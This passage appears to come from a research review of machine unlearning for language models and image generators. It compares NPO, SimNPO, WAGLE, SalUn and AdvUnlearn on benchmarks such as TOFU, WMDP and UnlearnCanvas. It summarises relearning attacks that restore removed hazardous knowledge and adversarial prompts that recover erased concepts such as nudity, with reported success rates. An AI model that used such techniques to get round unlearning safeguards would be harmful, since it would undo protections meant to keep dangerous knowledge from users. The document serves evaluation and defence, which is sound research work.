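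The next table compares WAGLE with updating all weights. The TOFU results are for Llama2-7B-chat and average several measures. The other benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Forgetting on WMDP is the share of biology and cybersecurity questions that Zephyr-7B-beta got wrong, and utility is its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Higher scores are better throughout, but random guessing among four answers would score 0.75 for forgetting on WMDP.

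| Benchmark and loss | Forgetting, all weights | Forgetting, WAGLE | Utility, all weights | Utility, WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, GradDiff | 0.516 | 0.535 | 0.812 | 0.813 |
| TOFU, PO | 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.889 | 0.894 |
| TOFU, NPO | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.562 | 0.619 |
| WMDP, GradDiff | 0.656 | 0.687 | 0.446 | 0.553 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.687 | 0.703 | 0.375 | 0.503 |

WAGLE mainly helps preserve utility. On WMDP, it preserved 11 to 13 percentage points of general knowledge while forgetting slightly more. GradDiff with WAGLE lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by only about three points from its original 0.582. The benefit seems to come from the choice of weights, at least on TOFU, where freezing weights at random did worse than updating all of them.

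The TOFU gains are harder to trust because the baselines differ so much between papers. In *SOUL*, Llama2-7B-chat had 80.75% accuracy on the remaining authors after unlearning with first-order NPO. In *WAGLE*, the same loss, model and task gave 52.54%, which WAGLE raised to 59.08%. The gap between the group's two NPO baselines is more than four times as large as this improvement.

### NPO and its bias towards the reference model

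NPO, short for negative preference optimization, is Zhang and colleagues' remedy for collapse. It adapts a way of training chatbots in which people compare two responses and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. NPO treats everything in the forget set as a rejected response and does without preferred ones:

ℓ_NPO = E over D_f of [ −(2/β) · log σ( −β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ]

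The reference model, π_ref, is the model before unlearning. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this one can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each example:

w = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

As the model forgets a response, π_θ falls below π_ref and w shrinks towards zero, which slows further unlearning. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Of the methods they tested on TOFU, only NPO with a retain loss made the model meaningfully forget 10% of the authors while keeping most of its utility.

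But the brake is off at the start. Before the first step the model still equals the reference model, so π_θ = π_ref and

w = 2π_ref^β / (π_ref^β + π_ref^β) = 1

for every example. NPO therefore begins as gradient ascent, and Fan and colleagues found that it lost much of its utility in the early rounds.

Fan and colleagues also objected to the weight NPO uses to slow unlearning. It depends only on how far a response's probability has fallen relative to the reference model, a problem they call reference model bias. For example, if the reference model gives one short answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01, NPO gives both the same weight once their probabilities have fallen tenfold, even though the first still has a probability of 0.09 and the second was unlikely from the start.

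They tested this by training a model on only half of a TOFU forget set and then trying to unlearn both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 on the half the model had memorised, which was the half that needed unlearning, and 0.47 on the half it had never seen.

### SimNPO: removing the reference model

Fan and colleagues' alternative, SimNPO, drops π_ref and divides by the length of the response, |y|, counted in tokens:

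ℓ_SimNPO = E over D_f of [ −(2/β) · log σ( −(β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x) ) ]

The full version also has a margin setting, which they normally leave at zero. The weight on each example becomes

w′ = (1/|y|) · 2π_θ^(β/|y|) / (1 + π_θ^(β/|y|))

Raising π_θ to the power 1/|y| gives the geometric mean of the text's token probabilities, so the term that slows unlearning now depends on how likely the text still is, regardless of its length.

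For example, a model might start by giving every token a probability of 0.9 in two responses, one of 20 tokens and one of 200. The table shows the weights at the start and after each token's probability has fallen to 0.5. It uses β = 0.1 for NPO and β = 2.5 for SimNPO, both within the ranges that Fan and colleagues tried.

| Method and stage | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, start | 1 | 1 |
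| NPO, later | 0.47 | 0.00002 |
| SimNPO, start | 0.043 | 0.0043 |
| SimNPO, later | 0.015 | 0.0015 |

These weights multiply a gradient that adds up over tokens, so it can be about ten times as large for the longer response. At the start, NPO may therefore push the long response ten times as hard as the short one. Later, it has almost stopped pushing the long response but still pushes the short one at nearly half strength. SimNPO's weights are always a tenth as large for the long response, which cancels the difference in gradient size. The small absolute size of SimNPO's weights matters less, because a smaller λ can restore the balance with the retain loss.

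The results fit this account. NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of TOFU's responses and 0.58 on the shorter half. Dividing by length also improved plain GradDiff, so part of SimNPO's advantage is probably unrelated to the reference model.

### SimNPO's results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

In the latest version of the paper, SimNPO's forget quality was 0.99 for unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors and 0.45 for unlearning 10%, compared with 0.79 and 0.29 for NPO. Forget quality is a p-value, and all four values are well above 0.05, so the differences are only weak evidence that SimNPO forgets better. SimNPO's model utility was 0.58 on the 5% task, compared with 0.57 for NPO, and 0.62 on the 10% task, compared with 0.55. On the 10% task, SimNPO's utility matched the retrained model's.

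However, model utility can hide a loss of knowledge that the model was meant to keep. After forgetting 5% of the authors, the model's answers about the remaining ones had an overlap of 0.54 with the correct text, compared with 0.97 for the retrained model. NPO's overlap was even lower, at 0.47. Good scores on real authors and world facts kept model utility close to the retrained model's 0.62.

MUSE tests whether a model can forget real news articles or the Harry Potter books, and it scores exact wording and factual knowledge separately. On the news articles, SimNPO's model scored 2.34 for exact wording and 44.84 for facts, while the retrained model scored 20.75 and 33.32. SimNPO's model had therefore forgotten too much of the wording but too few of the facts. Its knowledge of the articles it was meant to keep also fell, from 54.31 to 39.65. NPO did worse on both facts and retained knowledge,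 and almost the same on exact wording.

On MUSE's book data, SimNPO scored zero for recall of both the wording and the facts it was meant to forget, whereas the retrained model scored 14.30 and 28.90. For knowledge it was meant to keep, SimNPO scored 48.27, about twice NPO's 23.71 but much less than the retrained model's 74.50. The ideal privacy score is zero, and the paper gives two different values for SimNPO, −31.17 in the text and −19.82 in the table.

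On WMDP's biology questions, NPO and SimNPO both raised the error rate from 0.35 to 0.74, which is about what guessing would produce. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.48 with SimNPO and to 0.44 with NPO. RMU, an older method that changes only three layers of the network, reached an error rate of 0.68 and kept MMLU accuracy at 0.57. RMU looks like the better choice here for removing dangerous knowledge from a model that people still want to use. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SimNPO still works by pushing the model away from its trained state and so always reduces its utility somewhat.

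### What later comparisons found

The best independent support for SimNPO comes from Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), who compared eight methods on TOFU in *OpenUnlearning* and gave each 27 tuning runs. SimNPO had the highest overall score, 0.53, just ahead of RMU at 0.52, while NPO scored 0.15. Nearly all of the gap between SimNPO and NPO came from privacy, where SimNPO scored 0.63 and NPO 0.06. NPO removed more knowledge and had almost the same utility, but the overall score is a harmonic mean, so one very low component pulls it down sharply.

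The privacy score relies on membership inference attacks, which Dorna and colleagues found in the same paper to be among the less robust ways to measure unlearning. They also warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

Reports conflict on how well SimNPO preserves utility. It had a perfect utility score in *OpenUnlearning*, but *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with it often drift far from the original and lose much of their utility, even with a retain loss. The paper attributes this to the lack of a reference model, which leaves nothing in the forget loss to limit the drift. The utility lost by removing the reference model, as Fan and colleagues recommend, seems to depend on the task and the tuning.

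The damage may also fall mostly on neighbouring subjects. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) places both NPO and SimNPO in a "collateral-dominant" class after tests on biology and cybersecurity. On Wikipedia text, both scored about the same as a method classed as having no effect, so testing on general text alone would not have revealed the problem.

Newer work mostly uses SimNPO as a starting point. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a term to existing losses. Adding it to SimNPO gave the best overall results on both parts of MUSE, though the model forgot slightly too much on the news articles.

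### Relearning

Relearning is the return of removed knowledge when someone trains an unlearned model further. Fan and colleagues retrained their TOFU models on a fifth of the forget set, and forget quality fell more slowly for SimNPO than for NPO. NPO was especially weak when they retrained on the shortest responses, as expected from the length argument.

The OPTML Group returned to the problem without Liu in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025). They found that after a model was unlearned with NPO, one round of training on 20 forgotten examples lowered its error rate on WMDP's biology questions from 0.74 to 0.57. With 60 examples, the error rate fell to 0.37, close to its level before unlearning.

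They responded with sharpness-aware training, which is meant to find weights where the forgetting persists after small changes. It kept the error rate at 0.70 after 20 examples and 0.45 after 60, and reduced MMLU accuracy only from 0.44 to 0.42.

This advantage did not hold up in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026). On a relearning test where lower scores are better, plain NPO scored 0.302, sharpness-aware NPO 0.447 and SimNPO 0.541. The last two had also forgotten less before relearning. The paper also proposes an extra calibration step, which cut SimNPO's score to 0.003 and sharpness-aware NPO's to 0.074, but plain NPO's only to 0.260.

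## Testing whether a model has forgotten

Researchers usually test unlearning in image classifiers by choosing the forget set at random and averaging the results over several runs, but real deletion requests are not random. Averages can also hide large differences between runs. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues tested approximate unlearning methods on ten randomly chosen forget sets, each a tenth of CIFAR-10. One method, SCRUB, misclassified 12.42% of the forget set on average, but the standard deviation was 19.82 points, so one run is a poor predictor of the next. Even a stable average describes only typical images, and could hide a method's severe failure on a particular group of them.

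### Searching for the hardest forget set

Fan and colleagues therefore searched for the images that are hardest to forget. They wrote the search as a bi-level problem in which each training image, z_i, has a variable w_i that is 1 if the image belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. The inner problem performs the unlearning:

θ_u(w) = argmin over θ of Σ_i [ −w_i · ℓ(θ; z_i) + (1 − w_i) · ℓ(θ; z_i) ]

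The outer problem selects the m images to forget:

minimise over w: Σ_i w_i · ℓ(θ_u(w); z_i) + γ‖w‖₂², where the w_i add up to m

Here ℓ is the training loss. The inner problem raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on everything else. The outer problem searches for the images whose loss stays lowest despite this, which are the ones the unlearned network still recognises. The small γ term keeps the search stable.

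There are far too many possible forget sets to try them all, so the search lets each w_i take any value between 0 and 1 and follows the gradient. The difficulty is that changing w also changes θ_u, and tracking that effect normally requires expensive second derivatives. Fan and colleagues avoided this by solving the inner problem with signSGD, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient. A tiny change in w almost never flips a sign, so the derivative of θ_u with respect to w is almost always zero. The gradient for image i is then just

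ℓ(θ_u; z_i) + 2γw_i

Each round unlearns the currently selected images, then shifts weight from images the network has forgotten to images it still recognises. After 20 rounds, the m images with the largest weights w_i become the forget set. The shortcut ignores the larger changes that swapping whole images would cause, so it is not guaranteed to find the worst possible set.

A network retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 misclassified 5.28% of those images, and the membership inference attack judged 12.86% of them to be outside the training data. For the hardest tenth, both figures were 0.00%, the lowest possible values, so the retrained network classified every image correctly despite never having seen them. The pattern was similar on datasets with more classes. The retrained network's error rate on the forget set was 25.06% for a random set and 0.13% for the hardest set on CIFAR-100,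 and 36.40% and 0.78% on Tiny ImageNet.

Fan and colleagues suggest that this casts doubt on using retraining to define exact unlearning. A simpler explanation is that these images leave almost nothing to forget, because the network learns the same things from the rest of the training set. Their own results suggest this, since networks trained without the images that were hardest to forget were about as accurate as networks trained on data picked by dedicated selection methods, and on CIFAR-100 they sometimes beat a network trained on everything. In a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the set that was hardest to forget contained many blond women, a group the network learns easily.

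Fan and colleagues also reversed the search to find the easiest images to forget. The table shows each method's average gap to retraining on a tenth of CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| Method | Random images | Hardest images | Easiest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.37 | 9.10 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 4.36 | 0.08 | 27.24 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2.31 | 1.72 | 10.48 |
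| Random labelling | 4.38 | 24.88 | 11.40 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 11.94 |

Fine-tuning only the last layer barely changes a network, but it has the best score on the images that are hardest to forget. The retrained network recognises all of those images, so a method that does nothing will match it. This set is therefore mainly useful for detecting methods that forget too much. Methods that forget too little can be detected with the easiest set, where the retrained network misclassified 43.18% of the images, compared with 28.86% for fine-tuning and 16.76% for SalUn.

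SalUn had the smallest gap from the retrained network when the images to forget were chosen at random, but one of the largest when they were the hardest to forget. Membership inference accounted for nearly all of the increase. SalUn's network still labeled about 99% of the hardest images correctly, but the attack classified 96.43% of them as outside the training data, compared with none for the retrained network. This supports the objection that training on false labels leaves its own trace. The size of the effect varies by dataset. SalUn's gap rose from about 9 points to 35 on CIFAR-100, but only from about 11 to 17 on Tiny ImageNet.

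The search also works for whole classes and for prompts. In a test of forgetting most of the images from a tenth of ImageNet's classes, the retrained network misclassified 72.92% of those images when the classes were random and 45.92% when they were the hardest to forget. For image generators, Fan and colleagues chose ten prompts to forget out of 100, each pairing an object with a painting style. After unlearning with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the model could still generate images for the hardest prompts, such as horses in the style of Van Gogh. The evidence for this is a set of sample images without scores.

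### UnlearnCanvas: styles paired with objects

Those prompts came from a benchmark that Yihua Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *UnlearnCanvas*. They took 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, and used a commercial service to redraw each one in 60 artistic styles. Every image has both a style label and an object label, so researchers can check whether erasing a style damages the model's ability to draw objects, or the reverse.

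The artificial styles are also easier to recognise than real ones. A classifier correctly identified the style of 98.8% of the images that Stable Diffusion produced after training on UnlearnCanvas. With WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, the figure was 41.2%, which is too low for a reliable automatic test.

The test trains Stable Diffusion on the collection, erases one style or object, generates new images and classifies them. If the target is Van Gogh's style, the three main measures are:

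- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images prompted for Van Gogh's style that the classifier does not recognise as Van Gogh.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of images prompted for other styles that show the right style.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of images that still show the right object.

The table gives all three as percentages, averaged over 50 styles and 20 objects. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much the generated images, as a group, differ from real ones, and lower is better.

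| Method | Style: forgotten | Style: other styles | Style: objects | Object: forgotten | Object: other objects | Object: styles | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 65.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 | 131.4 |
| Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 182.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 54.2 |
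| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61.1 |
| SuppressEOT | 56.9 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 | 62.4 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 | 59.8 |
| EraseDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 |
| ScissorHands | 95.8 | 80.4 | 43.3 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 68.0 | 119.3 |

No method is best on every measure. UCE and ESD remove styles almost equally well, but UCE does far more damage to everything else, a difference that unlearning accuracy alone would not show. SalUn is the only method that scores above 85% on all six accuracy measures, though five others remove styles more thoroughly. SalUn took about 11 minutes, compared with 103 for ESD, but needed 30.8 GB of memory, nearly the most of any method.

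SalUn came from the same group as the benchmark. Yihua Zhang and colleagues searched for the best settings for SalUn and some of its rivals, but mostly ran ESD with its published settings. Unlearning accuracy also rises with any output that the classifier doesn't recognise as the target. When asked for an object that ESD had erased, the model often produced vague textures that the classifier labelled "sea" or "trees". SalUn, which trains the model to substitute other concepts, produced a wider range of objects.

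Erasing a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, was harder. ESD scored 91.42% for forgetting the combination but only 4.88% for keeping other objects in the same style, so it had erased nearly the whole style. SalUn scored 62.45% for keeping those objects but only 42.21% for forgetting the combination. The test is strict, because a dog in a different style still counts as a failure to forget.

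SalUn and ESD also performed worse when they handled unlearning requests one after another. By the time SalUn had erased six styles, its unlearning accuracy on the first had fallen from 84% to 64%, and its average retain accuracy from 85.43% to 60.19%. ESD's retain accuracy fell to 12.95%. Yihua Zhang and colleagues concluded that some methods leave knowledge in the model that later updates can reactivate.

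### AdvUnlearn: training against attacks

*To Generate or Not?* (ECCV 2024), which Liu co-wrote, found that unlearned image generators could still be made to produce erased content. Liu also co-wrote *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yimeng Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a defence called AdvUnlearn.

Adversarial training, an established defence for image classifiers, trains the network on inputs altered to fool it. AdvUnlearn applies the idea to prompts. An inner step searches for an altered prompt that makes the current model produce the erased concept, and an outer step trains the model to forget the concept under that prompt too. The two steps alternate 1,000 times.

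Simply adding this to ESD made the model harder to attack but badly damaged its ordinary images. AdvUnlearn therefore adds a penalty:

ℓ_ESD(θ; c*) + γ · E over C_retain of [ ‖ε_θ(x_t | c) − ε_θo(x_t | c)‖² ]

The first term is ESD's erasure loss for the altered prompt, c*. The second takes harmless prompts, c, from a retain set, C_retain, and penalises the model when its noise predictions for them differ from the original model's. The retain set has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", left after a language model removed any that might relate to the erased concept. Without this filtering, attacks on a model that had unlearned nudity succeeded 38.03% of the time instead of 21.13%.

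The other main choice was which part of the generator to train. ESD normally changes the UNet, the network that removes noise from the image, while AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that guide the UNet. The table shows the results for nudity. Attack success is the percentage of test prompts for which an attack recovered the erased content. Lower is better in both columns.

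| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | UNet | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | UNet | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |
| SalUn | UNet | 11.27 | 33.62 |

On the UNet, the penalty restored image quality but removed most of the added robustness. Training the text encoder instead balanced the two much better. SalUn resisted attacks even better, but its image quality was much worse. The penalty's weight, γ, controls the trade-off. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the match between images and prompts from 0.282 to 0.300 on a standard score (0.311 for the original model), but raised attack success from 13.18% to 36.63%. The default γ of 0.3 gives a score of 0.290, barely above SalUn's 0.287.

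AdvUnlearn did better on narrower concepts. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD. These rates depend on the attack used. The strongest of the four attacks that Yimeng Zhang and colleagues tried succeeded 39.44% of the time for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh's style.

The trained encoder also works in other models without further training. It cut attack success from 95.74% to 16.20% in a closely related version of Stable Diffusion, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, which is less closely related. Because the UNet stays the same, AdvUnlearn comes closer to blocking access to a concept than to removing it. Training is also slow, at about 79 seconds per step, or roughly 22 hours on one graphics processor. A faster version takes 12 seconds per step but raises attack success for nudity to 28.87%.

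### What later tests confirm and revise

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways of verifying unlearning and finds no standard framework. It separates behavioural checks, which examine a model's responses, from parametric checks, which examine its weights or quantities calculated from them. A model can pass one check and fail another. On the hardest CIFAR-10 images, for example, SalUn was within one point of retraining on unlearning accuracy but 96 points away on membership inference. A company could therefore report only the checks its model passes.

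Newer work on image generators follows UnlearnCanvas in measuring forgetting and side effects together. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) tests whether a model preserves concepts in the same domain as the erased one, then uses 5,000 general captions to check everything else. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) argues that robustness and utility are meaningful only when considered together, and combines attack success and FID into one score that is high only when robustness and utility are both good.

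Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, give a less favourable picture of AdvUnlearn. Their benchmark has 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials. After erasing "car", a model should no longer draw a small red car but should still draw a bus. They tested six methods, not including SalUn. AdvUnlearn's model still produced the erased object for 24.70% of the prompts that should have been blocked, the second-best result. But it produced the right object for only 54.90% of the prompts it should have preserved, compared with 92.17% for the original model. AdvUnlearn's good FID didn't reveal this damage, because FID compares whole collections of images and doesn't check whether each image matches its prompt.

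The same tests confirm that erasure spills over onto related concepts, but the ranking of methods differed. UCE preserved other objects worst on UnlearnCanvas but best of the six methods here, at 66.85%. Either ranking may depend heavily on the prompts and settings. Broad concepts such as "vehicle" were especially hard to erase. In six categories, members still appeared more than 80% of the time after a method had erased the category. Saha and colleagues also found that erasing the members of a category one by one worked better than erasing them all at once, so a series of requests doesn't always weaken forgetting as it did on UnlearnCanvas.

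Research on whether erasure lasts supports the suspicion that knowledge often survives it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that objects erased with ESD and UCE can reappear in high quality after a little further training, much as relearning restores knowledge in language models. This can happen without an attacker. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary customisation, such as teaching a model a new subject or style, can weaken or even reverse erasure. They propose "erasure persistence" as a third test alongside forgetting and utility, and list AdvUnlearn among the methods designed mainly for the first two. AdvUnlearn's robustness to altered prompts therefore does not guarantee that the forgetting will last once users retrain the model.

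Their own method, SHACE, is based on how attention heads behave. These components control how parts of the prompt and image influence one another. Some heads barely change when users customise a model, and in an erased model their outputs tend to drift back towards the original model's during customisation. SHACE identifies these heads in advance and freezes them during erasure, so that erasure has to change other parts of the model. Li and colleagues report that this makes erased concepts harder to recover. Like SalUn, SHACE limits which weights can change, but it chooses them to make the forgetting last.
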